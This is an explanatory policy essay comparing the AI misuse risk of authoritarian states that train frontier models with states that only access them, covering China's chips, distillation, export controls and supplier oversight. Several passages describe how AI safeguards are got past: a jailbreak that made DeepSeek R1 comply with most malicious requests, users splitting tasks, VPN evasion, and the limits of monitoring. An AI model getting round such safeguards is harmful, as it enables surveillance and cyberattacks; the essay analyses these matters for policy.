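# Authoritarian misuse of AI: states that develop frontier models and states that only have access to them

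## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Authoritarian misuse of AI is a government's use of AI systems to control its own people or gain power over other states, without the checks that courts, elections and a free press would impose. A developer state is one whose own companies or agencies train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) or models close behind them. An access state uses such models but has no domestic industry able to train them. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to build frontier models. Most authoritarian governments are therefore access states.

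In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian states are less dangerous if they only have access to frontier models and don't develop them. He wrote that, apart from China, most countries with less democratic governance have no companies that produce frontier models, and so they pose a "fundamentally different and lesser risk" than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The argument takes up one paragraph and a footnote of a long essay.

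### Amodei's ranking

Amodei's essay is about AI somewhat more advanced than what existed when he wrote it. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could be one or two years away. One of his fears is that somebody will use it to seize power. He judges how worrying an actor is by how much access it has to AI, how much political power it starts with, and whether it has a history of repression.

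He puts the CCP first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Their laws normally keep armies and intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those laws. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third, and AI companies are fourth.

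Of his three grounds, Amodei gives access to AI more weight than a record of repression, since he ranks a democracy that trains frontier models above a dictatorship that does not. He explains in a footnote that to seize power, one actor has to overcome everyone else, and that the actors to watch are the strongest ones and those closest to the technology. Third place in the ranking covers only countries with large data centres, so the ranking leaves out undemocratic states that rent their AI from abroad or download it.

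The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned this order in his reply, *On the Adolescence of Technology*. He thought it curious that AI companies come only fourth, and wrote that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blunter post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

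Amodei also has a stake in the matter as chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to frontier models and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). Two months before the listing, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. Anthropic campaigns for export controls, rules that require a government licence before chips, models or access to them go to foreign users. Testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic again asked for tighter controls.

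Such controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a ranking with the CCP at the top and AI companies at the bottom suits the campaign. Amodei admits that ranking his own industry is awkward for him. He has also accepted some commercial cost for caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei's motives are a good reason to check the claim against evidence from outside Anthropic, though they cannot settle whether it is true.

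### How a model is built and run

A model starts as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths when the model makes mistakes. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on narrower material, so that it does particular jobs well. Fine-tuning takes less computing power but much more human labour.

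Inference means running a trained model to do work, such as answering a question or sorting a million intercepted messages. It uses the same kinds of chips as training. Newer models need more chips for inference than older ones did because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. "Compute" refers to the chips and the data centres that house them. A government that wants to use AI on a large scale needs compute for inference even if it never trains a model.

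A model's weights are a file. Whoever has the file and enough compute can run the model, copy it and fine-tune it without having paid for the original training. But building the next model takes a new training run, with the chips, engineers and data that go with it. There is one shortcut, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies some of its abilities at low cost. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it helps a follower catch up but cannot, on its own, put a developer ahead of the leader.

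### The premises

Amodei's claim about access states breaks down into four premises, and evidence could count against each.

- Access states cannot push the frontier. Amodei grants that a country with large data centres can run frontier AI at scale, but holds that this gives it no ability to advance the technology. The premise would fail if such a state managed to train competitive models on imported or rented compute.
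- Most of them are less repressive than China. A state's repression level is how far its government uses violence, imprisonment, surveillance and censorship against its people, and several published indices try to measure it. "Most" is a weak word here. A majority could be milder than China while the few states with the most compute were not.
- The more repressive ones have no significant AI industry. North Korea is the only example Amodei gives.
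- Their main route to independent power is to seize data centres on their soil. Expropriation is the one danger he names for this group. He does not mention in this passage that a government might download a model, or buy one from a supplier that does not care how its customers use it.

The last premise is in tension with the ranking's entry on the CCP. There, Amodei writes that an AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare may be the default outcome in China and also in the autocratic states that import its surveillance technology. Those importers are access states, so if he is right, some access states are on course for the worst outcome he describes without seizing anything.

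### Four ways to have a frontier model

"Access" covers several arrangements that differ greatly in who controls the model, including who can see how the government uses it and who can stop that use.

A government may use a model hosted abroad, sending requests over a network to the supplier's machines, where the weights stay. The supplier can read the requests and the answers but cannot follow what officials do with the answers. It can also limit or end the service, and its own government can order it to do either. Ending the service is called a cut-off. The US government imposed one in 2026 when it blocked access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held that June, records that the reaction abroad was mostly alarm at an American "kill switch".

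It is less certain how well a supplier can police a state customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use. Fifteen already use commercial technology that is in production, but the paper counts them as ready only where the deployer (the party that serves the model to users) cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A well-funded security service has more capability than that.

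The second arrangement puts a foreign-run data centre on the government's territory, which makes the country a host state. The operating company holds the model weights and the administrator's passwords, and it can monitor and stop use much as it could from abroad. The government controls the land, the power supply and the police, so it can shut the data centre down or take it over. The Gulf states are the obvious example. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), while Gulf governments were offering energy and capital to attract developers. Amodei advises caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal safeguards.

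A state that hosts AI chips may not be able to develop frontier models. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud chips that divides the world by chip location into a "Compute North", with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South", equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A country could therefore count as part of the North because of foreign-owned data centers, even if none of its own companies could train a frontier model. According to the same paper, the location of data can also make a country's control look greater than it is, because autonomy depends on ownership and supply chains as well.

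The case is different when a state runs an open-weight model on its own chips. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter without the developer's permission, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The government becomes its own deployer, so no outsider sees its requests. Nor can an outsider end its use of the model, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. The state can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Foreign governments can still limit how much the state runs by restricting its supply of chips, but this doesn't let them control what it runs.

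A developer state is one where frontier models are trained domestically, and China is the authoritarian example. Because the laboratory is under its jurisdiction, the government can find out what has been built and use it without asking anyone abroad for permission. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Only the Chinese state can stop this. Outsiders can at most slow the development of later models, which export controls on chips are meant to do. Another government that downloads DeepSeek's R1 also gets a capable model, but it has no say in what DeepSeek trains next or whether DeepSeek publishes it.

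Governments combine these arrangements. The Stanford FSI memo predicts that countries will seek assured access to foreign models and chips while developing their own alternative, often a modified open-weight model, in case that access fails. If such a country is cut off, it loses only the difference in capability between the foreign model and its fallback.

### Harm at home and power abroad

Most of the uses discussed here come from Amodei's list. For surveillance, a model could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. For propaganda, an AI companion could get to know one person over years and gradually shape that person's opinions. Autonomous weapons, in the form of drone swarms, could fight a war or follow citizens without needing soldiers, who might refuse. A model could also give strategic advice, acting as what Amodei calls a "virtual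 Bismarck", and help plan a government's diplomacy, campaigns and economy. Cyberattack means using a model to break into other people's computer systems, which state-sponsored spies have already done.

Some of these uses mainly threaten a government's own people, while others mainly threaten other states. Amodei fears both, but the two kinds of harm depend on AI in different ways, so his distinction between China and the rest may hold for only one of them.

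A ruler who wants to repress his own population needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit. Because the population has no powerful AI of its own, it may matter little whether the government's model is the best in the world or a year behind. Amodei comes close to this view when he writes that even if several powers held each other in check, each could still repress its own population and would be very hard to overthrow. The Stanford FSI memo treats it as an open question which tasks "good enough" AI can handle and which need frontier models. Transcribing phone calls and flagging disloyal callers seems to need only "good enough" AI. If so, an access state's inability to develop frontier models protects its neighbours much more than its dissidents.

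Power over other states is relative. Amodei argues that a country whose army owned the geniuses would outwit every rival that lacked them. A government that rents its model, or downloads it after everybody else has, can hardly get that kind of lead over the country that trained it, so the distinction between developer and access states looks strongest here. But this assumes that a lead in models turns into military power, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. If a small lead gives little military advantage, China gains less over its rivals by training its own models, and the gap between China and an access state narrows. The gap could also narrow because an access state does not have to outmatch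 the United States to do harm abroad, and may only want to intimidate a neighbour whose AI is worse than its own.

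## What does a government gain when frontier AI is developed at home?

A government whose own companies train frontier models can use new capabilities before others get them, decide what the models refuse, and give orders to the people who build them. No foreign supplier can cut off its access to the models, and its laboratories can use each model to help build the next. China is the only authoritarian state with laboratories near the frontier, so it is the only place to test how much these advantages matter. Beijing commands its AI companies, but they depend on American chips and to some extent on American models, and in November 2026 the US government moved to cut off part of that supply.

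### Using a new capability first

A laboratory finishes a model some time before it sells or publishes it. Until the release, the model is available only to the laboratory, anyone it invites, and any government that can compel it to provide access. A state that relies on models developed elsewhere has to wait for the release, when its targets can get the model too.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and chains them together into working attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The developers of the Firefox browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same model could have found and exploited those bugs.

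The head start was short. In September 2026 an unnamed American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. The source is the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on the CCP. The developer presumably competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the US standards institute, also rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

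Five months is still enough time to break into many networks, and intruders may keep their access after everyone else has caught up. A head start matters less for repression at home. The Americans were first, so China has so far had a head start only over countries further behind.

### Deciding what the model refuses

During the later stages of training, the developer decides which requests a model will refuse and how it treats political subjects, and developers make very different choices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This does not show that Beijing asked for weak safeguards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published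 any safety evaluation results by 2025, so the companies may simply have put little work into safety.

A government mainly wants a model that obeys its own agencies, and an access state can get one by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Only a developer state can also shape the copies of a model that people in other countries use. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a company that adopts a model takes on the priorities and assumptions of those who trained it. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Shaping the models used in other countries gives a government more power abroad, but it does not need this to control its own people.

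### Commanding the companies

Beijing steers its AI companies through financial support and permits, and it has discussed using criminal law as well. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute keep leading developers operating despite heavy losses, according to the House committee. A company that depends on this support is poorly placed to refuse government requests.

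More recently, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover companies that put a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

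Companies had to start registering certain transfers that same day, a month before the public consultation closed. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Even so, a Chinese laboratory may now have to register with the state before publishing a model.

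In July 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Other ideas included making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund start-ups. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) notes that Beijing may never adopt these measures. If Beijing did restrict its best models to domestic use, Chinese agencies would have access to models that foreign governments could not use.

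An access state has no such levers over the maker of its models. How far the Chinese state uses its position is harder to establish. The House committees collected military purchasing notices, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises:

| Date | Models | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, open to local adaptation |
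| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Development of software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range, with support for "intelligent attack" |

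The notices are all requests to suppliers, and the committees did not point to any actual operation that involved DeepSeek. The notices are also weak evidence that domestic development matters, because any country's army can download an open-weight model and run it on an isolated network.

A direct line to the developers would be the one advantage here that a state that only has access to frontier models could not copy, but it also has the weakest evidence. The committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, whose work is thought to include cyber espionage, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what anyone discussed.

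China's military researchers have used American models as well as Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### Staying supplied and pulling ahead

No foreign government can switch off Qwen or DeepSeek inside China. A state that runs a downloaded foreign model is just as safe from a cut-off, but a state that develops its own models can also replace them as they go out of date. That ability matters more the faster AI improves.

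The pace of AI development may come to depend on AI itself. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building the next generation of models without human help. Better models would find better training methods, which would produce still better models, and the leader could extend its lead over everyone else. He calls this a "runaway advantage" and wants to be sure that no authoritarian state gains it first. An access state can rent a model to do AI research, but only the version that its developer chooses to release, and it has no frontier training run where it can use the results.

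Chips limit this loop, because laboratories need them to run the experiments that test new methods. Anthropic therefore expects a lead in compute to turn into a lead in methods. At present that would favour the United States, which has both the best models and the most chips. China can compete because it develops its own frontier models, but it could still fall further behind.

There was no sign of a runaway American lead in 2026. In May, Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and in November the House committee warned that even a six-month gap could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up by getting round export controls and copying American models. If so, China's independence is best judged by what it can make by itself.

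### What China can make for itself

Anthropic credits China with world-class researchers, plenty of data, and abundant cheap energy, but chips are its weak point. An analysis that Anthropic cites compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. It estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. This percentage can fall even if Huawei's output rises, because Nvidia's output is rising faster.

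The estimate is based on plans and covers only two companies, leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves and those of other Chinese makers. Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The ratio in the Huawei comparison is much higher, at 25 or 50 to 1, but Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, and Chinese AI companies use many chips that Huawei did not make.

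China cannot quickly make up the difference because export controls keep out the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chip factories use to print circuits. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict the supply and servicing of those too. China also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. Without this fast memory beside it, an AI processor sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly.

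Money is a further constraint. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories still lack the revenue and capital to buy as much compute as American ones. The House committee emphasizes how much state support those laboratories receive. Both can be right, since a subsidy can cover a company's losses without matching what its rivals invest. Almost all of this evidence on tools, memory and capital comes through Anthropic, which has campaigned for the controls.

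Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with chips for running models (inference) but struggle with chips for training, which is far more complex. There are too few chips even for inference. According to The Decoder, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR, and prices rose by 20%. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned customers its V4 model would have trouble handling demand until Huawei shipped its new systems in quantity.

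The two kinds of harm that Amodei fears require different uses of chips. A security service sorting intercepted messages needs chips for inference, the task Chinese chips do best. An attempt to overtake the United States requires training models, for which China still relies on foreign hardware.

### Smuggled, rented and copied

Some American chips reach China illegally. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have also rented such chips abroad. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips that they could not legally import. Until November 2026, US export rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

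Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, gives laboratories capabilities that chips alone do not. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Anthropic has an interest in the claim as both a competitor and a victim, but it also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which the laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said it saved them from building their own data pipelines.

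After American companies started to block the practice, Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Zhipu had been relying on American outputs. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

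### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and reports about its training conflict. In February a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips, but would not say how the US government got its information, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Responding to similar reports, Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence and that such smuggling "seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie.

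Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of American hardware, but DeepSeek's technical report names both Nvidia and Huawei. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), the company used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to check its method of dividing the model's work among chips.

The best evidence that V4 was trained on Blackwell chips comes from its weights. Training starts from random numbers whose arrangement depends partly on the number of cores in the chip, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, Will DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting numbers and layouts for ones that reproduce the traces. Both versions of V4 matched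 Blackwell chips, and the smaller version's match held when tested on a physical Blackwell. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This identifies only the hardware on which DeepSeek created the starting weights. The company could have moved the run to other chips afterwards, but it had little apparent reason to, given the trouble Chinese chips have with training. DeepSeek very probably trained V4 on Blackwells. The reports about Huawei make sense if they refer to running the finished model, since Huawei announced support for V4 within hours of its release.

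Nobody has established where the Blackwell chips were. If they were in Inner Mongolia, they were almost certainly smuggled, because no US licence to export them to China has been reported. DeepSeek might instead have rented them legally in another country. Unemployment Labs draws no conclusion about where they were or whether anyone broke the rules.

The same fingerprint appears in recent models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent match Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 may be an exception to the reliance on Nvidia. The delivery company says it trained the model entirely on other specialised chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the weights. Zhipu also said in January that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips.

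DePue estimates that each of the Blackwell runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, and that the largest cluster would cost $150 million to $200 million. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth more than ten times as much. Export controls therefore have to stop even fairly small quantities of chips to prevent a training run altogether.

### The American rule of November 2026

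On 19 November 2026 the United States closed much of the gap in the law on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on shipments by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a seller to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when a data centre later changes its customers.

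"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100, one of Nvidia's Hopper chips, rates just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Blackwells are more than twice as powerful, and a data centre would exceed the limit with fewer of them than DePue's best estimate for any of the Chinese training runs. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

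Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies operating there. It repeals an earlier export control on model weights, which the government had not been enforcing. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's assertions about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

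Most of the effects are still only predicted. Sources quoted by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The same article reports that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as caught between the US government and their American rivals. The sources for the delays are anonymous and spoke within days of the rule, before anyone knew how many licences Washington would grant or how well it would enforce the limits.

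### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic described two ways the competition might turn out by 2028 and asked for tighter rules on foreign data centres, among other things.

In the scenario it prefers, the United States and its allies have also stopped most smuggling, restricted the export of chipmaking tools and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases something as new as Mythos Preview was in 2026, China doesn't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington can bargain with Beijing over AI safety from a position of strength.

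In the other scenario, the United States leaves gaps in its controls or loosens them. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China makes up for this by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. The Chinese military uses AI to break into infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres on older chips across poorer countries. China can spare these chips because it has American ones for its own use.

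Anthropic uses the scenarios to argue for a policy and does not assign them probabilities. In both, American decisions determine how far China gets. Anthropic does not include a third scenario in which China catches up despite strict controls, through better chips of its own or methods that need less compute. It also does not explain what would happen to people in China under the scenario it prefers. Their government would still have models only one or two years behind the best in the world, and by 2028 those would be far more capable than anything it had in 2026.

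### Is China partly an access state?

China partly depends on other countries for its chips. Its leading laboratories train on American hardware that they rent, smuggle in, or already owned before export controls tightened, and a foreign government can make all of this harder. The November rule puts Chinese companies in the same legal category as companies from every other country under a US arms embargo. China's laboratories also depend on foreign models for distillation, though nobody has measured how much.

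If China lost access to foreign chips, it would keep the models it already has. Moonshot, for example, would still have every model it has trained, but it would release new ones half as often.

DePue's estimates also show that hardware is not the main difference between China and richer access states, since many governments could afford $200 million for a cluster of chips. The main difference is that China has thousands of engineers who can turn such a cluster into a near-frontier model, and legal authority over the companies that employ them. Export controls do not take away the engineers or the authority.

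Anthropic's position involves some tension. If China depends on American chips as heavily as Anthropic maintains, then Washington has a weaker form of the leverage over China that suppliers have over access states, and the difference in risk between China and those states is smaller than Amodei suggests. He would probably answer that this leverage may not last. He ranks China first partly because it is the country most likely to overtake the United States.

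### Would controls make China self-sufficient?

One objection to export controls is that they push China to build the industry that would free it from them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe how this might happen. DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, and Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove that its chips work, so each supplies what the other lacks. In September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027. Unnamed industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

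Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence that this will threaten the American lead. The first point is true but does not fully answer the objection. Government money could not get DeepSeek's engineers to work on Huawei's software while they could still get better chips from Nvidia, but the shortage gives them a reason to. Huawei still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, though, so China could become self-sufficient and still have much less compute than its rivals.

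Whether the export controls benefit the United States depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and the critical period will probably fall within those years. If he is right, any help the controls give Huawei in the 2030s will matter little. But if powerful AI takes fifteen years, the United States may have given up its leverage for a temporary lead.

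Anthropic presents Chinese opinion on the export controls as divided. Executives at leading laboratories say compute is a chief constraint and blame the controls. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. It is mainly officials and state media who call the controls futile, and Anthropic suspects them of trying to influence American policy. The Hangzhou government's account of V4 fits this pattern. It describes a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance", although DeepSeek very probably trained the model on Nvidia's chips. Beijing has also defended its companies directly, as it did in October 2026 after Washington banned DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government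 Systems* (2026).

American companies have their own reasons to present China as a special danger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) notes that delays at Zhipu and Moonshot would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers. Anthropic's proposals for 2028 include promoting American AI abroad, and the House committee's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Nvidia, however, loses sales under the same U.S. controls. Evidence of China's dependence on American chips also comes from sources other than its competitors. People familiar with the Chinese companies' plans reported the delays, and the weights that DeepSeek and Moonshot published themselves contain traces of Blackwell.

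## Can a foreign supplier stop a government from misusing rented AI?

A government that rents a hosted model is more exposed to outside control than China is, because the supplier can read its requests, refuse them or close its account. If suppliers used these powers well, that would be a strong reason to agree with Amodei that states that only have access to frontier models pose a lesser risk.

So far, suppliers and their governments have often cut off access, but late. Suppliers have closed hundreds of accounts, and in June 2026 a US order took two models offline worldwide the day it arrived. But several surveillance and propaganda operations carried on with other tools after a supplier refused or banned them, and in the largest known case it was journalists who found the misuse.

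### How a supplier controls a hosted model

A supplier's first chance to exercise control is when a customer signs up. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power verify their customers' identities, as banks must. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to do this before selling access to advanced chips. Egan and Heim argued that renting gives more control than exporting, because a supplier can end access to a chip at any time but cannot take back one it has sold. The supplier also knows how much compute each customer uses, which might reveal a large training run, but a secret police force sorting messages could look like any other busy client. An identity check catches a ministry that signs up under its own name but misses an official with a personal account or a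 contractor who does not mention the client.

Suppliers also refuse users from certain countries, usually by checking where the connection comes from. A VPN gets around this check by routing traffic through another country. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group, probably in China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs. Its members claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland, mostly during mainland office hours, which suggested that they were based there.

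Every customer agrees to usage rules. Microsoft's, for example, forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The supplier still has to detect violations, but when it finds one, the rules allow it to end the contract without breaching it.

Suppliers look for violations using classifiers, which are programs that scan requests for signs of misuse, and investigators who follow up. Anthropic used this approach to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But the monitoring doesn't cover what a government does with the model's answers, and a request to match names with phone numbers looks much the same whether the government is planning a vaccination campaign or a round of arrests.

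The model can also refuse a request, which takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on a human noticing the misuse. But a model judges a request mostly from what the user has told it. A user may hide the purpose, split the job into innocent-looking pieces or use a jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no supplier can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A supplier can close an account, but the user keeps everything the model has already produced, including working software, and can try again under another name or with another supplier.

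Finally, the supplier's own government can order the company to end access. Such an order goes further than anything a company would do voluntarily, but the government has to learn of the danger from someone else.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day and kept its other models running.

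The government was worried about a jailbreak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. It says that the letter contained no details, that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it had a point about consistency, since by its account every competitor's safeguards had such weaknesses too.

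The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Most export rules apply to a whole industry. The department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

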